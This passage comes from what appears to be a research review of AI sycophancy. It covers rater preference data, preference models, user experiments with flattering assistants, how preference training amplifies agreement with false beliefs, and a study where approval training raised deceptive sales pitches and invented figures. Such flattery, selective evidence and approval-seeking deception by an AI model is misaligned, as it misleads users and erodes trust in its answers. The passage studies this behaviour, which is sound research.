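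Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to classify whether each user's claim was valid, and then to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples, the model's classification of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The researchers applied this method to 41,783 cases from hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of Arena's leaderboard) and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries chose among four answers.

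In hh-rlhf, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The gap also depended on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
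|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The hh-rlhf raters mostly rewarded agreement when it was deserved, while Chatbot Arena's voters, at least on moral and interpersonal questions, rewarded it most when it wasn't. In hh-rlhf, the gap also fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes claims, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. Chatbot Arena's voters write the questions they vote on, so these results fit the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are worse judges of answers to their own questions. The results don't confirm it, because the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters.

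Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check agreement against. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore examined whether answers protect the user's "face", sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. They used GPT-4o to label three behaviours: validating the user's feelings, giving indirect rather than clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time.

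In 10,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, 47% of the preferred answers were indirect, compared with 41% of the rejected ones. Few answers in either group validated the user (5% and 4%). On 1,445 requests for advice from three other datasets, 38% of preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. These differences were statistically significant. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing, the behaviour closest to endorsing a false belief. People therefore slightly favoured comfort and tact, but not answers that accepted a doubtful premise. The labels don't show whether the comfort was excessive, since a kind reply to somebody in distress also counts as validation.

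### When the falsehood is well argued

Sharma and colleagues reused their 266 misconceptions to test what happens when truth and agreement conflict. The preference model had favored the agreeable falsehood over a bare correction 95% of the time. In a fairer test, they compared the falsehood with a full paragraph explaining why the user was wrong. Five crowd workers judged each pair, without internet access or any other way to check facts.

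The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, according to the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. The easiest level included "money is the only form of wealth", and the hardest included the claim about the sun's colour. Crowd workers generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose. At the hardest level, the average worker chose the falsehood in just over 35% of cases. The preference model also usually scored the full correction higher, but at the hardest level it gave the falsehood the higher score 45% of the time.

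The falsehoods had unusual advantages. A model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 versions of each, and a preference model picked the most appealing one. Sharma and colleagues describe no such selection for the corrections. But the raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the researchers expected them to be more reliable than the users would be.

Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the "falsehoods" may be true. About half of the misconceptions came from an existing test of truthfulness and from a podcast that debunks health claims. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers verified them with a web search and GPT-4's help. The hardest level includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", a claim on which an informed rater might reasonably side with the user. Some of the 35% may therefore reflect disagreement about the facts.

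Even at the hardest level, the correction won nearly two thirds of the votes. In the worked example, that win rate was more than enough for training to favour the truth. But this is an average, so the falsehood could still have won on some misconceptions, and training would amplify those. Taking the majority vote of the five workers improved the results but did not remove the problem, because a majority vote only helps on questions that most raters get right.

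### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what raters miss when they aren't asked to choose between a true answer and a false one. One group of crowd workers marked 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, either because the second group didn't notice them or didn't mind them.

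A second experiment suggests that many raters don't notice. The researchers had five models write answers under hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, among other styles, and again asked crowd workers to mark errors. To estimate the true error rate, they carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

| Style of the answer | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
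|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the styles in the reverse order of their measured error rates, finding the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones. Experts checked about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% for ordinary answers and 24.6% for authoritative ones is only two or three answers. It is therefore uncertain whether authoritative answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. The gap between the crowd workers' and the researchers' assessments is much larger. Cautious answers were also shorter, which probably explains why they contained fewer mistakes.

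The instructions told these workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, but many apparently relied on their impression instead. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question, workers marked those as less factual too, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. People seem to see errors in an answer that makes a bad impression and overlook them in one that makes a good impression. Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive.

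Raters seem to dislike expressions of doubt more than they like expressions of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for both. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and so were expressions of doubt (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, texts that expressed doubt won 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

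The effect is small, and Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the texts were true. A writer who expresses doubt may know less and give a worse answer, so raters may have been right to mark it down. The finding also seems at odds with ELEPHANT, where the preferred answers were more often indirect, but the two probably measure different things. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" admits ignorance about a fact the user asked for, while a vague reply about a quarrel with a girlfriend spares the user's feelings.

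### Experts and crowd workers

Better raters might catch the errors that most raters miss. Two 2023 papers, *LongEval* and *Style Over Substance*, tested this in different ways. *LongEval* planted errors in summaries, so the correct answers were known, and asked people to spot them. Crowd workers with good track records were right 62% of the time on a yes-or-no question, not far above guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The freelancers also agreed with one another far more than the crowd workers did, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.15 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement).

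The freelancers were experienced writers but not experts on the texts. Spotting a planted error in a summary mostly takes careful comparison with the original, so their advantage may come from care and skill. Spotting an error about tax law or medicine may require knowledge that careful reading doesn't provide.

*Style Over Substance* (2023) asked crowd workers and experts to judge answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and turned the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. On accuracy, crowd workers gave short, correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major factual errors 955. With an eight-point difference, the correct answer would win only about 51% of comparisons on accuracy. Experts did better, but they also missed some errors.

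Song's doctoral thesis, *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, compared how crowd workers and specialists in seven fields, including history, economics and biology, judged long answers to questions. Crowd workers often missed factual errors that the specialists reliably found, and tended to favour concise answers. The appeal of length varied across studies, however. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive, and in *Style Over Substance* experts had a stronger tendency than crowd workers to find longer answers helpful.

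### What preference models make of the choices

The preference model that a company fits to such votes can exaggerate what the raters wanted. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For sycophancy, they wrote 100 opinionated questions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and added flattery and agreement to one answer in each pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Four preference models fitted to human-preference data chose it at a similar rate, but three general-purpose models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

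Companies increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, and written instructions may not be enough to stop these judges from favoring sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had Google's Gemma model choose between answers under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

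Preference models can also exaggerate people's dislike of doubt. Zhou and colleagues gave an open-source preference model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82, and doubtful ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings means that the plain one should win more than 99% of the time, although people only slightly favoured plain statements. The model had probably seen few such fragments in training, so the exact figure means little. But newer models share the tendency. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that preference models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

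Sharma and colleagues examined what happens when a company optimises for such scores. They used the preference model from Claude 2's training and measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is giving a text more praise when the user says they like it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing an answer to fit the user's tentative guess.
- Mimicry is repeating a user's mistake, in this case the attribution of a famous poem to the wrong poet.

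In one test, researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The more answers they sampled, the less answer sycophancy and mimicry they found. In the other test, they tracked Claude 2 during reinforcement learning. Feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose, while answer sycophancy hardly changed. Mimicry therefore fell with one method and rose with the other, although both used the same preference model. A preference model rewards many qualities at once, and some, such as truthfulness, work against sycophancy.

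Claude 2's preference model could have done better with what it had already learned. It consistently selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before each conversation. They also had it choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to deceive, some of which corrected the user anyway. For the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, while a perfect selector would have ended up with one less than 25% of the time.

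Human raters may not be responsible for all of this, because Claude 2's preference model also learned from AI judgements about harmlessness. Preference training also does not always increase sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models through training and found that this stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

### Raters with nothing at stake

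In all of these choices, unlike in ordinary use, the rater sees two answers side by side. This probably favors correct answers, because any contradiction between the two gives the rater a reason to check.

Most raters also never act on the answer, which probably makes them less likely to choose the correct one. A crowd worker who approves a wrong dosage or a bad argument for quitting a job gets the same pay, so a low check rate may reflect how little raters gain from checking rather than their ability to do it. Even Chatbot Arena's voters, who ask their own questions, vote before they can find out how the advice turns out.

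Zhou and colleagues ran a game in which participants saw 50 questions about obscure capital cities, each with an answer from an AI agent called Marvin, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. Participants learned their result after every round. When Marvin's correct answers all sounded confident and its wrong ones all sounded doubtful, participants soon relied on nearly all of the confident answers and almost none of the doubtful ones, making the right choice 97% of the time. Expressions of doubt helped participants avoid losing points in this game, although they slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning in the preference datasets.

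Another group met a Marvin who was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. These participants fell for his confident errors 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds, his confidence was perfectly reliable, but they made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group whose Marvin had started out underconfident. Each group had only about 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. The game also told participants after every question whether they had been right to trust the answer, feedback that users of real assistants mostly lack.

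## Whether users return to the assistant that flatters them

Raters usually compare two prepared answers to someone else's question. Ordinary users talk to one assistant about their own problems, see no rival answer, and later decide whether to use it again. Several research groups have imitated this situation by letting people chat with an assistant, controlling how sycophantic it was, and then asking whether they would use it again.

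Their results help measure the taste for confirmation that Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed in newspaper readers. Like those readers, users might want some sycophancy, but only up to a point. Competition would then push a blunt assistant towards flattery but also limit how much an assistant could flatter before losing users.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and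 morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, October preprint).

People who talked to the affirming version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right in the conflict, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

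The affirming version was realistic, endorsing users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do. The condemning version was a poor stand-in for a candid friend because it also condemned people who had done nothing wrong, and they had good reason to rate it badly. This objection is weaker for the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. The affirming answer contradicted that judgement, yet participants still rated it higher and were more willing to return to its source.

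Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant. This assistant offered several perspectives without taking sides and had the same tone instructions as the sycophantic one.

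Every other day for three weeks, participants discussed topics such as relationships and careers with their assigned assistant. Compared with people assigned the neutral assistant, those assigned the sycophantic one felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to follow the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over time, even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. Other measures, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or declined slightly. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The researchers set the schedule, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have come back unprompted.

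In a separate experiment that more closely resembled a market, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, and then pick one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from random picking. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice.

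Much of the appeal therefore seems to come from feeling understood. In another of the group's experiments, people rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. A market with several suppliers could serve the 45% who chose one of the other two assistants, while a single supplier that followed the majority would not.

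### Economic decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026, revised October 2026), Conlon and Schwardmann studied what people decide after talking to an assistant. They recruited about 1,500 participants and gave each one ten tasks from a set of 30 that other researchers had collected. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and shares, and choosing how much of three dollars to give to a stranger.

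Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, chatted for about three minutes with a standard assistant, or chatted with a more sycophantic one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning. The standard assistant was already sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it flattered users more than it criticised them in all 30 tasks.

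Chatting with such an assistant drew people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 among people who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that it would drive them apart. The chats also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

Slanted advice can bring people with opposite leanings closer together because it still contains information. If 62% of the considerations an assistant gives support a user's leaning, the other 38% oppose it, and she may not have thought of those. People converged more when the assistant gave more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments. These correlations don't prove that the content caused the convergence, but the comparison with a more sycophantic assistant is stronger evidence because participants were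 randomly assigned to it. When that assistant raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, the convergence nearly disappeared. Even so, it did not push people further apart than they would have been without advice.

There is no correct amount to give to a stranger, so a generous person and a stingy one don't necessarily decide better when they converge. The gain on tasks with correct answers is better evidence that the advice helped, though it is also modest.

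### Whether users want more flattery

After each chat, participants in the same experiment rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect. The more sycophantic assistant scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, both on five-point scales. On average, participants wanted the same assistant again about 65% of the time. They chose the more sycophantic assistant again 1.5 percentage points less often than the less sycophantic one, a difference not significant at the 5% level.

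The extra flattery may not have caused this small drop. The more sycophantic assistant also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, so people may have been reacting to the missing information. If so, their approval depended slightly on accuracy. The underlying model mattered more than the flattery, as participants chose GPT-5.2 again 5.6 points more often than the older GPT-4o. On tasks like these, a company would probably attract more users with a better model than with a more flattering one.

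Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one that put accuracy before agreement, and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. To measure accuracy, they asked factual questions and then repeatedly challenged the answers. Separately, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and then rated that version.

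| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Standard | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the accuracy-first version well over half a point lower than the standard one for respectfulness and satisfaction on a five-point scale, and they also trusted it less. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the standard one. Accuracy fell from the accuracy-first version to the standard one, and fell further in the sycophantic versions. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a quarter-point gain in approval for the sycophantic versions.

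The policy questions had no correct answers, so these participants didn't knowingly prefer wrong ones. Because the instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree, Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. If it was the tone, a company could change it and lose less approval without giving up accuracy.

If users rewarded ever more sycophancy, competing companies would presumably supply it. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the main consumer products of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were slightly less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024, with an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage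 points a year. About three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's standard assistant, and all of them were less sycophantic than the enhanced one.

This would be expected if companies had found the level of sycophancy that users like best and stayed there. It would also be expected if companies used similar training methods or feared complaints, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. The test covered only first replies to short messages about economic tasks, so it could have missed sycophancy that builds up during a conversation or depends on what an assistant remembers about its user. In 27% of cases, the replies contained no identifiable consideration on either side, and the researchers counted these as balanced, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

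### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues found that people return to an assistant that affirms them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy. These findings are compatible because the studies compared different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared a condemning assistant with one that affirms users about as often as commercial products do, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a commercial level with higher ones. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, which covers part of both ranges, people wanted more agreement than the accuracy-first version gave them but showed no sign of wanting more than the standard version gave.

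The comparison condition also affects how harmful sycophancy looks. The experiments on personal conflicts had no group that decided without advice, so the difference in conviction could arise because the sycophantic assistant made people more self-righteous, because the other assistant made them doubt themselves, or both. A follow-up by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people suggests that self-doubt played some part. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic assistant were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than people who had talked to a neutral one. These measures differ from conviction and willingness to apologise, so they don't settle the matter.

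The subject probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar convergence in moral and non-moral tasks, but deciding how to split three dollars hardly threatens anyone's self-image, whereas admitting to having treated a friend badly does. In most of the economic tasks, better decisions also earned more money, which gave participants a reason to value information over comfort. Participants asked for the assistant's help more often on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity.

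### Politics, praise and slanted facts

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun control and abortion. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, a chatbot instructed to validate people's views made those views 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control condition and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that challenged them reduced extremity by 2.28 points, but people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more.

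A chatbot without special instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme. Similarly, the standard assistant in the economic experiment was sycophantic but did not drive people apart. In both cases, sycophancy noticeably harmed people's decisions or moderation only after researchers increased it, and even then the harm was limited.

Rathje and colleagues then separated validation from one-sided facts. The sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one only when the chatbots supplied facts. Enjoyment, however, came from validation, as PsyPost reported in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. What people liked was therefore partly separate from what changed their views. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than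 flattery did. In principle, an assistant could acknowledge a user's concerns warmly and still give her the facts on both sides.

Users may also find slanted arguments harder to notice than praise. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either paid compliments or stayed neutral in tone. People rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

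| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem more authentic when it stayed neutral, but less authentic when it paid compliments. People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more and to intend to keep using it. A chatbot that agrees with users may therefore win approval most reliably by sounding impartial. Learning to distrust compliments like "That's an excellent point!" would not protect users from this kind of agreement.

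The effect was small, and the compliments were apparently subtle, since people rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. But compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a person, which was associated with greater trust. Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in people's attitudes towards driverless cars.

### Whether experienced users see through it

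Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and adjust for it. Suppose an assistant always shifts its estimate of a fair price ten dollars towards the user's guess. A user who knows this can shift it ten dollars back and recover the original estimate. If the assistant starts shifting by fifteen dollars without her knowing, her correction leaves her five dollars off. This would explain why the standard assistant did no harm on average, while the unusually sycophantic one removed the benefit.

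As the theory predicts, advice drew people who used AI at least weekly closer together than it drew those who used it less often. But weekly users also found the conversations more useful, and they may differ from other people in many ways besides their experience of flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, familiarity with AI did not protect people from flattery. Participants used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the affirming assistant as for the condemning one, which doesn't suggest they were correcting for a bias.

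Users are more likely to notice sycophancy when it produces factual errors. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) describes an experiment with 100 people, some of whom used an assistant that agreed with false beliefs during factual tasks. Those participants relied on it only 58% of the time and said afterwards that they trusted it less, while trust rose in the control group.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how far discounting could protect a perfect reasoner. The user starts out undecided between a truth and a falsehood. In each of 100 rounds, she voices one of the two views, choosing each with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot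 picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view she just voiced, and may make it up. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood.

A naive user believes the chatbot is impartial. Each piece of evidence changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so she becomes 99% confident in the falsehood once she has seen twelve more pieces of evidence for it than for the truth. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot. It happens in about half of conversations with a chatbot that is always sycophantic, because the chatbot supports whichever view she voices first, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

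Banning fabrication helps but doesn't solve the problem. When the user voices the falsehood, a flattering chatbot that can report only true evidence still finds a supporting item 64% of the time, because that is how often at least one of its two items points the wrong way. An impartial chatbot would report such an item only 40% of the time. Selection alone can therefore make the evidence seem to favour the falsehood to a naive user who has begun to lean towards it.

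An informed user knows how the chatbot might behave but has to work out during the conversation how often it is sycophantic. She is misled much less often than an uninformed user, but a chatbot that is sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds still misleads her more often than an impartial one. At higher rates she notices the pattern and becomes sceptical. Chatbots that select true facts mislead her more often than those that fabricate, apparently because selection is harder to detect.

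The risk to her is small, however. Evidence that favours a claim by 99 to 1 is at least 99 times less likely to appear if the claim is false than if it is true. She can therefore become that confident of a false claim in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even small increases in risk matter when a product has a billion users.

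The simulation and the economic experiment don't contradict each other. Conlon and Schwardmann measured average decisions after chats of about three minutes, while Chandra and colleagues counted rare disasters in long conversations. People could benefit from the advice on average even if a few of them became certain of something absurd.

Real users also don't know exactly what strategy the chatbot follows, whereas the informed user does. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, combined a similar theory with an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help. In the classic version of this task, from 1960, a person who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 may guess that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", when it is really "any increasing numbers". An assistant that offers only examples like 8, 10, 12 says nothing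 false, but these examples fit both rules, so they can't reveal the mistake. Batista and Griffiths conclude that such conversations can leave people with beliefs far from reality.

A user who successfully discounts a chatbot's flattery avoids the falsehood but still can't learn the truth from it. In the simulation, an informed user who faces a highly sycophantic chatbot learns to ignore it and stays roughly as undecided as she was at the start. Discounting also can't restore a fact that the assistant left out, since the ten-dollar correction works only because the user can still recover the honest estimate.

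## What happens to models trained to win approval

In the experiments on users, researchers set how sycophantic each assistant would be and measured how people reacted. In preference training, by contrast, people's reactions change the assistant. In some experiments, this training turned a slight tendency among raters into a strong one in the model, while in others it made the model more accurate.

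### When a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Training reweights answers by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β the penalty weight, so the share of agreeing answers grows if and only if

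average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) among corrections

Both averages weight each answer by how often the starting model gives it. If β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition reduces to agreeing answers having the higher average score. If β is small, each average depends mostly on the few best-scoring answers.

Gentle and hard training can have opposite effects. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with the user and that every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 3, so agreeing answers average only 0.3. Gentle training with β = 10 lowers their share from 50% to 49.6%. Harder training raises it to 64% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.5. A company that tested the model after gentle training might conclude that its raters discouraged sycophancy, then get a sycophantic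 model by training harder on the same data.

Companies can also use a preference model without further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that this multiplies an answer's probability by N × q<sup>N−1</sup>, where q is the share of possible answers that score no higher. With 32 samples, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times as likely. Only an answer's rank matters here, whereas preference training also responds to how far its score exceeds the others. This may be one reason why Sharma and colleagues saw mimicry fall with one method and rise with the other.

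Shapira and colleagues tested how often preference models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from a user, such as a tentative wrong guess or the challenge "Are you sure?" A model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and public preference models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

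The same preference model can therefore push a model towards the truth on most questions and away from it on a large minority. The exact share is uncertain, because the model wrote its answers under instructions to agree or to correct, and its answers without those instructions might score differently. But across all the prompts, a model was more sycophantic after full preference training than before it.

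The theory also suggests a way to remedy this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with β = 1, a penalty of 0.57 points would keep the share of agreeing answers at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents sycophancy from growing while changing the outcome of training as little as possible. They did not train a model this way, and doing so would require software that reliably detects agreement even when the user only hints at a belief.

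### Training for three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight billion parameters each, to win over customers, voters and social media users. For each of 1,024 electronics products, the model wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each character chose which product to buy. They did the same with campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies and with posts based on news articles. They instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

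In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate whichever version most characters had preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the characters said about the two versions. After text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of sales comparisons against the untrained model, 54.9% of elections and 52.4% of social media comparisons. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%.

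GPT-4o then checked the texts for several kinds of harmful content. These are the shares it flagged before training and after text feedback:

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Speeches with populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Speeches with numbers not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
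| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Posts with numbers not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract gives relative increases, which sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Its "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a set of 1,024. The abstract leaves out Llama's fall from 7.78% to 5.53%. The 14.0% rise it reports in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches per 1,024.

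Two of the abstract's three trade-offs also combine results from different training runs. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% gain came from Llama trained with the simpler method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from Llama trained with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points in sales. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, but Qwen gained only 2.4 points in that run. These errors don't change the general direction. In the run where Llama gained 4.9 points, its disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%.

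"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any number missing from the source. For example, it flagged a post that said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. This test would flag a correct figure that the model got from elsewhere and miss a false claim that contained no number. Llama may therefore have improved on social media because it became more careful or just because it used fewer numbers.

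El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models' average lead over the untrained ones was larger with this audience, but harmful content rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, against 18 of 20 with the first audience. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every case, while invented numbers in posts fell in three cases out of four. The effect of training for approval on accuracy evidently depends on the audience and the kind of falsehood.

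El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people. Participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but only 38 people made them, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

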